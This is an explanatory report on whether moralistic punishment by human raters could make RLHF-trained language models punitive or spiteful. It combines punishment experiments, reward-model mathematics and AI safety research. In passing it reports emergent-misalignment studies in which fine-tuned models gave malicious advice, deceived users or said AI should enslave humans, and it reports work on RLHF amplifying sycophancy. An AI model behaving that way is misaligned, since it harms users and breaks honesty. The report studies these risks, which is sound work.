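# Whether moralistic punishment by human raters distorts the values AI systems learn

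## Moralistic punishment and how human ratings train a model

Companies that build AI language models, the programs behind chatbots, pay people called raters to compare the models' answers, and then train the models on those comparisons. Some of the answers deal with wrongdoing. A user admits to a lie, or asks what a thieving colleague deserves, and the rater has to decide which of two answers handles it better. The wrong didn't harm the rater, and the wrongdoer will never know who the rater is. Psychologists and economists have studied people in roughly this position for decades, and many of them choose to punish. The worry is that some raters judge more punitively than they or their society would endorse, and that models trained on their ratings learn to do the same.

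Suppose a user confesses to a chatbot that he cheated a friend when they sold a motorbike they owned together. He lied about the price, which left the friend 200 dollars short, and he asks what to do now. A rater compares two replies. The first calls him a thief and a false friend and urges him to tell everyone they both know what he did. The second tells him he did wrong and helps him plan how to confess to the friend and pay the money back. The rater chooses the first.

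The rater's choice is only rough evidence of what they think should happen to someone who cheats, since they may have thought the shared friends needed a warning or may have just liked the prose. It does not show whether they disapprove of cheating, because both replies treat the cheating as wrong.

### Punishing on someone else's behalf

Moralistic punishment means making someone worse off because the punisher believes they did wrong. It is called third-party punishment when the punisher is an observer who was not harmed by the wrong, and revenge when the victim retaliates. DeScioli and Kurzban (2009) argue in *Mysteries of morality* that the two should be kept separate. Revenge is common among animals and easy to explain, because it changes how others treat the avenger. Third-party punishment is rare in other species, and its benefit to the punisher is much harder to identify.

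Antisocial punishment is the punishment of people who behaved fairly or generously. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, documented it in experiments where people pay into a common fund and can then pay to fine one another. In some of the 16 groups they tested around the world, people punished high contributors as much as low ones. A rater would do something similar by marking down a reply for praising a user who gave away his bonus.

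A rater who picks the harsher reply does not quite punish anyone, though. DeScioli and Kurzban distinguish wanting wrongdoers punished from wanting to punish them oneself. The large crowds at public executions are good evidence of the first desire, but they don't show that the spectators would have made a sacrifice to carry out the sentence. A preference comparison, in which a rater chooses the better of two replies, also measures the first desire, because the rater gives up nothing by being severe.

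Laboratory studies mostly measure punishment that costs the punisher money. The standard tool is the third-party punishment game. *Audience effects on moralistic punishment* (Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien, 2007) summarises the version that the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher ran. One player holds 100 points and may give some to a second player, who has none. A third player watches with 50 points. For every possible gift, she states how many of her points she would spend to cut the first player's earnings, and each point she spends removes three of the first player's. Points convert into money at 0.3 Swiss francs each, so she has 15 francs at stake. She cannot earn anything by punishing, so an observer who cared only about money would never spend a point.

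Fourteen of the 22 observers paid to punish. Against a player who gave nothing, they spent an average of 14 points, which took 42 from him and left him with 58, more than the 50 he would have kept by sharing equally. So the observers did punish selfishness, but not enough to make it unprofitable. The share of observers who punish also varies considerably with the design of the experiment. Kurzban and colleagues cite one experiment in which only 15% of observers punished unfair players, about the same as the share who punished fair ones, and another in which 10% did and the average amount spent was ten cents. They judge that the punishment in earlier studies ranged from negligible to modest.

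These figures cannot be applied directly to ratings. The games show that uninvolved people will pay to make a stranger lose money for behaving badly. If punishing were free, more people might do it, or the same people might do it more. But a rater judges prose about a wrong and cannot take money from the wrongdoer.

### Retribution and deterrence

Why people punish matters as much as how often they do. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, set out two rival justifications. On the view they call just deserts, the wrongdoer has earned a penalty in proportion to the wrong, and the penalty needs no further purpose. On the deterrence view, a penalty is worth imposing only so far as it prevents future offences. A person with a retributive motive wants the wrongdoer to suffer for its own sake, whatever follows. (This is also the motive closest to what some AI researchers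 fear in machines under the name of spite.)

Most real punishments serve both retribution and deterrence, which makes the motives hard to tell apart. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) separates them with a game. Two players entrust money to a third, the trustee, who may return up to half of what he receives or keep it all. One of the two then gets five francs, which he can spend to reduce the trustee's earnings. In the open condition, the trustee receives a message about the punishment. In the hidden condition, he never finds out, and the experimenters arranged the payments so that he could not work it out from his earnings. If people still pay to punish him in the hidden condition, deterrence is not the reason, because he cannot learn from a punishment he does not know about.

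Participants did pay to punish in secret, including when the trustee had cheated the other player and not them. Observers were more likely to punish unfair trustees than fair ones even when the trustee would not find out. This evidence is limited, because the matching difference in the amounts they spent fell just short of significance (p = .052), and the 111 punishers were all men, with an average age of 23. Observers also punished more when the trustee would hear of it, so they were also motivated by deterrence, or at least by the wish to send a message. The finding that carries over to raters is therefore only that some uninvolved people want a cheat to lose out even when no good can come of it, though less strongly than the cheat's victim does.

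### From a comparison to a trained model

The method that turns raters' clicks into a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe its two main stages, the training of a reward model on the pooled choices of many crowdworkers and the optimisation of the language model against it. Spelled out, the process runs like this:

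1. A language model writes two replies to the same prompt.
2. A rater picks the better one, and the developer stores the prompt, the replies and the choice.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on a large stock of these choices. It takes in a prompt with one reply and puts out a single number, the score.
4. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

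The third step needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(A)) turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable by minimising the sum of −log P(chosen reply beats rejected reply) over all comparisons.

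In the confession example, if 60 out of 100 raters prefer the condemning reply, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41 in favour of condemnation. If 90 prefer it, the gap is about 2.20. The formula treats each rater's choice as a noisy reading of one common scale, so it gives the same 0.41 whether all 100 raters wavered or 60 firmly preferred condemnation and 40 just as firmly preferred the other reply.

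In the fourth step, the algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model, without any contact with the raters. Even a small difference in scores pushes the model towards the higher-scoring reply, so a 60–40 split among raters in favour of condemnation can produce a model that condemns far more than 60% of the time, unless the developer limits how far the model may move from its starting point, as developers usually do. The reward model also scores replies to prompts that no rater ever saw. If it learned from cases about cheated friends to give higher scores to replies that favour exposing wrongdoers, it could do the same for advice about tax evasion or a quarrel at work. Few people can check for this. Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that developers had seldom released reward models or evaluated them rigorously.

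The stored choice doesn't record why the rater made it. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) criticise developers for also leaving the rating standard open. They quote Anthropic researchers who wrote in 2022, about helpfulness and harmlessness, that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Raters can therefore apply their own strong views, whether about cheats or about grammar. The same paper cites experiments in which people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. A preference for the condemning reply is weak evidence of punitiveness until someone has ruled out other explanations, such as the replies' length or grammar.

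Some developers skip the reward model. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues explain that in direct preference optimisation, the developer tunes the language model itself to make the preferred replies more probable and the rejected ones less so. The training still relies on human choices, so any distortion in them reaches the language model more directly.

### What human ratings still do

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai et al., 2023) describes how Anthropic replaced human raters with AI for some purposes. The developer gives an AI model a question, two replies and a written principle, and asks which reply fits the principle better. The answers then train a reward model in the usual way. In Anthropic's more standard set-up at the time, people still compared replies for helpfulness, while AI compared them for harmlessness. This division affects how much raters'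 moralistic punishment could shape the model, because it is not obvious whether replies to a confession would be compared for helpfulness or for harmlessness. Even a rater who is asked only which reply helps a cheat more is still judging how to treat him.

By 2026 Anthropic had made written principles the declared target of training after the initial phase, which it says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is aimed at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. It also reports there that crowd workers, whom it reaches through data work platforms, help improve the models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which they try to provoke bad behaviour. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) adds that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include feedback from users, and describes a test of political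 even-handedness graded by another Claude model.

So human comparisons are still used in training, alongside the constitution and the AI judges. Their share matters a great deal, but the passage on crowd workers does not give it. A punitive streak among paid raters would have little chance to affect the model if they now judge mainly style and usefulness, but plenty if they still compare replies to confessions. Moving the judgment to an AI model does not settle the matter either, because that model learned from human writing, which also contains condemnation.

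### Who knows the rater

People often call raters anonymous, but a person can be anonymous towards some people and known to others. Four relationships matter here.

Raters are nearly always anonymous to the person they judge, and often no such person exists, because the developer or another model made up the confession. Raters therefore have no reason to fear retaliation, which normally restrains moralistic punishment. DeScioli and Kurzban mention a study of people who confronted drivers for parking illegally in spaces for the disabled, in which three men assaulted one of the people doing the confronting. Raters are usually anonymous to each other too, since most of them work alone at a screen and never meet. They are almost completely anonymous to the public, because nobody outside can look up who preferred which reply, so they can't gain a reputation for severity or mercy.

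The employer is different because a platform must tie work to accounts in order to pay its workers. It can also compare each account's answers with those of others, or with answers it holds to be correct. The AI company may see only an identification number, but someone involved can usually trace a judgment to a worker and drop that worker for it. The rater therefore has reason to give the answer the employer seems to want, whether that is harsher or milder than the rater's own.

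Kurzban and colleagues show how an experiment can separate these relationships. In one condition, observers sealed their deductions in envelopes and dropped them through a slot into an opaque bin, so not even the experimenter could tell who had spent what. In another, each observer met an experimenter outside the room and counted out the money. A later experiment added a condition in which the other participants would also know. Working raters most resemble the people who faced the experimenter alone. This comparison needs care, because observers in the later experiment spent about three times as much on punishment when other participants would know as when they were anonymous, whereas a simple account in which anonymity encourages punishment predicts the opposite.

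### Too harsh compared with what

Calling a rater too harsh only makes sense relative to a baseline, and there are at least three possible baselines.

One standard for distortion is what the same raters would endorse on reflection, and there is some reason to expect their ratings to differ from it. Carlsmith and colleagues found that people stated a strong preference for deterrence, yet seemed to consider only what the offender deserved when they sentenced individuals. In the experiment by Crockett and colleagues, participants rated their own retributive motives at only 1.75 on a five-point scale, against 3.06 for deterrence, and the retributive ratings did not match how much they had spent on hidden punishment. People evidently do not have a good understanding of why they punish. They might still endorse the punishment, because someone who learns that he sentences by what offenders deserve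 might revise his theory of punishment rather than his sentences.

Another baseline is the opinion of the people who will use the model or live with its advice. This is the natural standard for anyone who thinks a model should reflect its public. Using it requires deciding which public counts and surveying that public on the same replies. Herrmann and colleagues found differences between groups, so the same rater could be severe by one country's standard and lenient by another's. A population can also be harsher than its raters, in which case the raters would be too lenient by this standard.

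The remaining baseline is the penalty needed for deterrence, and it is the only one that can be calculated. A rational person won't cheat if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. The man with the motorbike gained 200 dollars. If such lies are detected one time in four, the penalty has to be worth more than 800 dollars to him, so paying back the 200 is far too little. A gentle reply is therefore not always the best deterrent. Carlsmith and colleagues suggest that low detection rates, more than the harm done, probably explain why eighteenth-century Britain hanged paupers for petty theft. But the man in the example confessed voluntarily. Punishing people who confess teaches them to keep quiet, and a scolding in a private chat deters only the person who reads it.

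Whether a rater's click counts as too punitive can depend on the baseline. The condemning reply might be harsher than the rater would defend the next day, about as harsh as the public wants, and milder than deterrence requires.

### The links of the worry

The worry is a chain of five claims, and different kinds of evidence test them.

| Link | What has to be true | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters are too harsh | They judge wrongdoing more severely than a named baseline | Comparisons of their verdicts with their own considered views, with population surveys and across societies |
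| Anonymity frees the harshness | The same people judge more severely when others cannot identify them | Laboratory experiments that vary who learns of the decision; observation of behaviour online and in daily life |
| Ratings show it | The harshness appears in labels and preference comparisons, and not only in games with money | Labelling experiments |
| Combining does not cancel it | The harsh judgments survive the aggregation rule, the method that turns many ratings into one training signal | Mathematical analysis, and re-analysis of data that keep each rater's answers separate |
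| Training transmits it | The finished model responds more harshly than it would have done with other ratings | Training experiments that change the ratings and nothing else; tests of finished models |

The link about anonymity is the only one the worry does not depend on. Raters who were just as severe under their own names would train just as severe a model. But whether anonymity causes the harshness affects the choice of remedy. If it does, a developer could reduce the harshness by making raters answerable to someone. Otherwise, that effort would be wasted or might even make things worse.

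Tests of finished models directly measure the outcome people care about, but they can't show what caused it. A model that condemns too readily may have learned to do so from raters, from its early training text, or from an overly stern written principle. Separating these causes requires an experiment that varies the ratings. No study appears to have followed the whole chain, from who knows the rater to what the model says, so any case for or against the worry has to combine results that each cover one or two links.

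## The theoretical case that punitive ratings produce punitive models

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) argue in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that training could give an AI system a lasting wish to harm others, and they count human feedback among the possible causes. They wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, and their concern is powerful agents that bargain and fight with one another, which are very different from a chatbot that scolds a user. It therefore helps to split the theoretical case into two claims. The first is that punitive ratings make a model's replies more punitive, and fairly simple mathematics shows how that could happen. The second is that a model trained this way comes to want wrongdoers to suffer, which has much thinner support.

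### Spite and conflict

Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". The word "intrinsically" excludes punishment meant only to deter. Their examples are a general wish to thwart others, hostility to a particular group, and retributivism or vengefulness, meaning the wish to harm others who seem to have wronged the agent or broken a norm.

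This definition of spite is broad. It covers anyone who paid to punish a cheat in secret because they thought he deserved it, as some of the men in the experiment by Crockett and colleagues may have done. It probably also covers most people who think a murderer should suffer even if nobody ever hears of it. Few English speakers would call these people spiteful, so the claim that an AI could learn spite in this sense from humans is less startling than it sounds.

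Spite narrows the range of settlements that both sides of a conflict will accept. Suppose two AI systems dispute 100 units of a resource. If they fight, they destroy 40 units, and each has an even chance of taking the remaining 60, so a fight is worth 30 to each on average. An agent that cares only about its own share will accept any settlement worth more than 30, so a deal can give either side between 30 and 70 units. Now suppose each agent also counts half of whatever the other holds as a loss to itself. A fight is then worth 30 − 15 = 15, a settlement that gives the agent x is worth x − (100 − x)/2, and the agent holds out for at least 43.3. If each agent counts the other's holdings in full, it holds out for 50, and an equal split is the only settlement both will accept. A narrower range makes a fight more likely because neither side knows exactly what the other will accept.

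Macé and colleagues describe this mechanism in words: a spiteful agent loses less from destruction, because the other side loses too, and gains more from victory. They add that spite could stop well-meaning AI systems from forming alliances against dangerous ones, and that an agent which values harm might inflict it even without a dispute. A retributive agent has none of these motives until it believes someone has done wrong, but in a dispute each side easily comes to believe that of the other. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences, rather than habits or skills, because agents generally try to preserve what they want, so an early influence on an AI's preferences might last even if the rest of the effort to align it fails.

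### Four routes to a spiteful system

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could select for spite. Spite may work as a commitment, because others give in to an agent they believe will fight even at a loss. It may also benefit the agent directly. For example, if developers keep whichever agent scores highest relative to its rivals, lowering a rival's score helps an agent as much as raising its own. A system may learn spite from people, by imitating them or by inferring what they prefer. Or spite may arise because a lesson generalises badly. For example, agents in training might all cooperate because each threatens to punish any betrayal for ever. Since no agent betrays another, the threat is never carried out, and training never corrects its severity.

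Raters matter only where a model picks up spite by imitating or inferring human preferences. Macé and colleagues claim only that training may select for a spiteful objective if it uses demonstrations from a person who often retaliates without benefit, or any human preferences consistent with spite. They recommend filtering such feedback but don't estimate how much of it there is, and they note that researchers dispute whether laboratory findings on third-party punishment hold outside the laboratory. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also distinguishes between dispositions that come from competition and those that come from human data. It lists vengefulness among the human tendencies that could worsen conflict, but notes that other human biases could make conflict less likely.

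### Ten raters and one reward

The argument so far does not explain how people's choices affect a model's behaviour. Suppose ten raters compare a harsh and a mild reply to the same confession. Three prefer the harsh reply with probability 0.9, and the other seven prefer it with probability 0.4.

1. The developer pools the choices. The harsh reply wins with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55, although seven raters in ten would usually pick the other one.
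2. The reward model fits that split. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the harsh reply scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.
3. The developer trains the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. With β = 0.1, the odds of the harsh reply rise by a factor of exp(0.20/0.1), about 7.4.
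4. If the model began by giving the two replies equally often, it now gives the harsh one about 88% of the time.

If all ten raters had been like the milder seven, the pooled split would have been 40 to 60 against the harsh reply, and the trained model would have given that reply less than 2% of the time. The other three raters increased the harsh reply's share of the ratings by 15 percentage points, which increased its share of the model's output by 86 points.

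The example depends on several assumptions:

- The probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 are invented, and each rater keeps to the same one throughout.
- Every rater judges equally many pairs, and the developer ignores who made which choice. Other ways of combining the same ten raters give other results.
- The reward model reproduces the 55–45 split exactly. A real one learns from many prompts at once and fits each pair only roughly.
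- The learning algorithm finds the best possible balance of reward and penalty.
- The value β = 0.1 suits the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward would have the same effect as halving β.
- The model starts from an even split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the final split depends on the starting one as well as on the reward, and that replacing the Kullback-Leibler penalty with another measure of distance does not remove this dependence.
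- The replies differ only in harshness, and no other part of training affects them.

The answer is very sensitive to some of these, as the effect of changing one at a time shows.

| Change to the example | Harsh replies after training |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Two harsh raters in ten | 50% |
| One harsh rater in ten | 12% |
| The seven milder raters prefer the harsh reply with probability 0.3 | 31% |
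| β = 0.5 | 60% |
| β = 1 | 55% |
| The model starts with 10% harsh replies | 45% |

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) derives the same chain for a different distortion, the effect of stress on raters. If a fraction f of the ratings comes from people who are more likely by δ to prefer some kind of reply, the pooled probability rises by f × δ, which is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 in the example above. The paper's illustration uses a much smaller rise, from 0.50 to 0.53, which produces a reward gap of 0.12. Even with that gap, and β = 0.1, a model that started out equally likely to give either reply would give the favoured one 77% of the time.

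A real prompt has a vast number of possible replies. For that case, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training makes a trait more common exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among replies that have the trait than among those that lack it. If the optimisation is weak, comparing the average rewards is enough. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any trait that a reply can have or lack.

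A harsh reply can therefore win most comparisons and still become rarer. Suppose there are ten equally common milder replies. Raters prefer the harsh reply to each of nine of them 60% of the time, but prefer it only 1% of the time to the tenth, which offers a really good plan for paying the money back. The harsh reply's log-odds of winning average about −0.09, so weak optimisation makes it less frequent. This means that raters' tendency to punish matters most where no mild reply is much better than the rest.

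Shapira and colleagues also tested their prediction. For each prompt that contained a user's mistake, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, agreement earned a higher reward on average. They then generated several replies per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of replies, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. So a slant in the reward predicts which way behaviour moves. Nobody has shown the same for punitive replies. The test also begins with the reward model, so it doesn't establish how the slant got there.

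### Whether the errors cancel

Some raters are more lenient than the public would endorse, and others are harsher. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that these errors cancel across many ratings only if they are independent and centred on the right answer. If one group leans towards harshness and no other group leans equally far towards leniency, collecting more ratings just measures the lean more precisely.

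This answer is correct, but it weakens the case, because training amplifies whichever side is ahead and has no bias towards severity. With two harsh raters in the example instead of three, the errors cancel exactly, and with one, training suppresses the harsh reply. The case therefore depends on whether real raters lean towards harshness overall, and some pressures push the other way. Raters who like to see a user agreed with will favour leniency when the user is the wrongdoer, though they will favour severity when he is complaining about somebody else. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk themselves suspect that raters under strain prefer replies full of immediate, unconditional validation, which would presumably make a model softer on people who confess.

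At least one finished model explains people's motives more charitably than people do. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) describes a test in which Gemma 4 12B, a small model tuned to follow instructions, explained why an employee had reported colleagues for misleading customers or kept quiet about them. It named a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues in 0 to 1% of its answers, compared with 8.5 to 16.3% among human participants. A model that rarely attributes malice to people has less reason to condemn them, though suspecting malice is different from punishing it.

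Raters' errors can also cancel out on average but remain in particular cases. If raters are too hard on thieves and too soft on tax evaders by the public's standard, their average severity can still match the public's. But the reward model's scores depend on what each prompt is about, so it can learn both errors.

### From harsh wording to a wish to harm

The ten-rater example concerns only which reply the model gives. A preference for stern language need not turn into a goal of making anyone suffer, and one small experiment supports this objection. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a Llama model trained on about 2,000 factual answers that were rewritten with swear words but otherwise unchanged. The model became rude, but the author found only about ten clearly malicious answers among the 75 that an automated judge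 rated worst, and thought that nearly all the model's answers fitted the sort of person who swears a lot. The same model trained on the clean answers gave no malicious ones, so the swearing did some damage, though not much.

Training on harmful content has had worse effects. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises an experiment in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then misbehaved on unrelated subjects in as many as half of their answers, for example by giving malicious advice, deceiving the user or claiming that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* argues that this happens because general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution than misbehaving only on the narrow task, though models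 can learn to do that too. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), models trained on psychopathic traits endorsed harmful actions in 50% of moral dilemmas where both duty-based and outcome-based ethics reject the harm. Models without this training did so in 22%.

How far a trait spreads is somewhat predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models on answers that showed a bad trait in one subject, then measured the trait in other subjects. For models trained on dangerous medical advice, the rate of dangerous answers about medicine closely predicted the rate for home repairs, and one curve fitted all five models. Sycophancy spread almost completely, while unsafe advice spread less. Training only the later layers of the network reduced the spread of unsafe advice.

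Condemnation is partly like swearing and partly like bad medical advice. The harsh reply in the motorbike case calls the man names, which is a matter of wording, but it also urges him to tell everyone he knows what he did, which is advice that would hurt him. A model might also have learned from human writing that such advice goes with other traits. The working hypothesis of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* is that models contain "personas", bundles of traits that occur together in text, and that training one trait can bring out the rest. The Center's 2026 programme has moved from measuring traits such as spitefulness and punitiveness to studying how they emerge. According to *What is malevolence?*, most malevolent traits in people correlate with one another, vengefulness is related to retributivism, and such traits are compatible with moral convictions. But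 many people who want a thief punished are not malevolent, and nobody knows whether a model would associate a stern reply with them or with malevolent people.

These experiments suggest that a model trained to give harsh replies could develop harmful aims, but none of them trained a model on punitive replies. They also trained models to imitate examples of bad behaviour, which is a much stronger training signal than a 55–45 preference in comparisons.

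### The use of punishment

A model that never sanctions anyone can be exploited. The usual illustration is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Over ten rounds against a player who always defects, a player who always cooperates earns 0 and the defector earns 50. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, earns 9 against the same opponent, and the defector earns only 14.

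In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of this game between language models and fixed strategies. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was catastrophic in hostile settings. But Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which forgave more readily than any other model, outperformed OpenAI's models in direct competition. These were all small models and are now well out of date, but the result suggests that the OpenAI models didn't lose because they forgave too readily.

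Macé and colleagues consider a version of this objection to their own work: if an AI that shares human values seems less spiteful, hostile rivals may offer it worse deals. They reply that rivals often won't know how spiteful it is, or will have already settled on their strategy. They also expect work against spite to matter most when alignment has failed, and they think a bad deal for a misaligned AI is no cause for concern. On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm. But if rivals can't see spite, it can't deter them either, which makes it less plausible that spite arises as a commitment. The argument that it arises through raters is unaffected. The reply about misaligned systems is little reassurance to a company whose current model mostly does what it should.

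Deterrence doesn't require a retributive motive. Tit-for-tat stops punishing as soon as the other player cooperates, and it would work just as well for a player who took no pleasure in punishing. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor therefore uses "punitiveness" only for a tendency to punish wrongdoers out of proportion, and insists on separating it from norm enforcement and deterrence.

The separation isn't perfect, though. Once the offence is over, punishing may harm the punisher and bring it no benefit, and a threat to punish anyway deters only if others believe it will be carried out. A retributive agent would carry out the threat gladly. An agent without that motive would have to stick to a policy it chose in advance, which Macé and colleagues warn may be difficult to train. Taylor leaves open whether teaching a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive.

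Information also makes forgiveness easier. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) argues that a cooperative agent can safely forgive only if it can tell an honest mistake from exploitation. When the experimenters let language-model players exchange messages, the chance that one type of player returned to cooperation after both had defected rose from 0.09 to 0.22. A user who confesses and asks how to make amends has sent this kind of message, so the objection that forgiving agents can be exploited gives raters little reason to prefer the reply that condemns him.

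### Predicting punishment without wanting it

A model trained on punitive ratings may learn to predict when people punish without becoming punitive itself, much as a historian can predict which crimes drew the largest crowds to hangings without wanting anyone hanged.

The reward model only predicts raters' choices, so it has probably learned to predict their punitive judgments without acquiring punitive values itself. But the developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, and the raters' punitiveness carries over into its behavior. If those responses are harsher than the public wants, users get bad advice whether or not the language model holds punitive values.

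The objection does succeed against the stronger claim about goals. A model might condemn cheats only because condemnation earns reward in this setting, and stop when the setting changes. Or it might have acquired a lasting goal that it would pursue even where raters had never rewarded it. Both models would give identical answers to the training prompts. Macé and colleagues think the outcome could depend on the order of events in training. If a model's early, rough motives develop into its final goals, a small amount of retribution at the start could have a lasting effect. If the order makes no difference, only the overall training objective and the network's built-in tendencies matter. In either case, they are not confident that anyone can steer the goals of a misaligned system.

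### How large the effect might be

In theory, a modest lean toward harshness in the ratings can become a large one in the model or shrink to nothing. The outcome depends on things that theory alone can't determine: how many raters are harsh and by how much, how far the others lean the opposite way, how many comparisons involve wrongdoing, and what the rest of training does to the same replies. A developer knows its own β and can measure how often its model gives harsh replies before training, but the facts about raters have to come from studying raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the size of the effect in their own version of the chain has not yet been measured in real systems.

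Measuring the raters' lean may be harder than it looks, because raters often share an employer, a region and a set of instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a guessed correlation of 0.1 between the judgments within a group, they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. With 1,000 independent choices, a 55–45 split is about three standard errors from a tie. With 48, it is less than one standard error away, so a developer who checked would see no clear sign of the lean, even though the reward model would still fit the split.

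## Laboratory experiments on anonymity, audiences and pay

Experimenters can test directly whether anonymity makes people harsher by changing only who will learn of a verdict. In most such experiments, observers punish less when nobody will know what they did, contrary to the concern that anonymity makes raters harsher. These results don't settle the question for raters, because many of the observers had to spend their own money to punish and may have preferred to keep it when they thought nobody was looking.

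### Sealed envelopes

Kurzban and colleagues ran two experiments with students at the University of Pennsylvania. In each, one group of students played a game for money, and the experimenters picked a case in which a player had taken advantage of a partner. Other students then received a photocopy of that player's decision and could pay to reduce the player's earnings, by three dollars for every dollar they spent. In the instructions, the experimenters called this only a "deduction".

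In the first experiment, the culprit could have split $40 equally with a partner who had shown trust, but took $39 of it. Observers had $7 they could spend on punishment. Of the 24 who sealed their decision in an envelope, 9 paid to punish, as did 9 of the 19 who had to count out the money with an experimenter. A test on the amounts spent narrowly missed significance (p = .06), even though it was one-sided. Kurzban and colleagues then compared how many people in each group had spent more than half their money, and found a clear difference (p = .002). They ran this second test because the first had fallen short, so the experiment is weak evidence on its own.

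The second experiment used a less ambiguous betrayal. After one player cooperated, the partner could cooperate too, which gave each player $25, or defect, which gave the partner $30 and the first player nothing. Observers had $10 they could spend on punishing a partner who had defected. Kurzban and colleagues added a group of observers who expected to stand up and announce their spending to everyone in the session.

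| Who would know | Observers who paid | Average spent, all observers | Average spent, those who paid | Average loss to the defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 of 31 (42%) | $1.06 | $2.53 | $3.18 |
| The experimenter | 17 of 26 (65%) | $2.54 | $3.88 | $7.62 |
| Experimenters and other participants | 20 of 30 (67%) | $3.17 | $4.76 | $9.51 |

With an audience, more people punished, and those who did spent more. Punishment rose significantly when the experimenter alone was watching and when a roomful of students was watching too, but adding the students produced no significant further increase (p = .74). This comparison matters most for raters because their only audience is usually the employer.

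The anonymous observers punished too lightly to deter defection, because the defector gained $5 by defecting and lost only $3.18 to them. The observers with an audience took away more than $5.

The observers' explanations suggest that anonymity mostly made it easier to be selfish. One anonymous observer saw "no reason not to take as much money as I could", but thought it right to deduct at least a little. Independent judges read all the explanations and scored the anonymous observers' selfishness at 4.83 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.46 for those who expected to face the others in the room. A rater keeps no extra money by sparing a wrongdoer, so this effect of anonymity should not carry over to ratings.

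The judges also rated comments from observers who had an audience as slightly angrier, at about 2.4 on the same scale, compared with 1.86 for observers without one. If an audience makes people angrier as well as more willing to spend money, it could also make raters harsher. Kurzban and colleagues advise caution because the differences are small and come from comments that people wrote after deciding.

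Anonymity seems to matter less to victims. Kurzban and colleagues point to a 1995 experiment by Bolton and Zwick, in which people who had received an unfair offer gave up money to punish it about as often whether or not the experimenter could find out. A rater who has suffered the kind of wrong a prompt describes might likewise care little about who is looking.

### Signing petitions in front of an audience

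Signing a petition takes a few seconds and no money, which makes it more like rating. In *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking*, Jordan and Kteily (2023) asked Americans to consider real Change.org petitions, in four studies with 10,343 participants. Democrats saw a petition to fire either the Los Angeles police chief or a professor accused of making racist comments on Twitter. Republicans saw one asking Amazon to stop selling "Blue Lives Murder" merchandise. Before deciding whether to sign, participants could open two news articles that gave some reason not to.

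The audience was an evaluator, another participant from the same party, who had 50 cents and could share it with the person deciding. The first two studies tested what evaluators rewarded. In the first, they gave signers about 15 percentage points more of their money than they gave people who had declined to sign. But they gave somewhat less to signers who had spent little time on the opposing view. They considered these signers more loyal to the cause but less fair and less competent.

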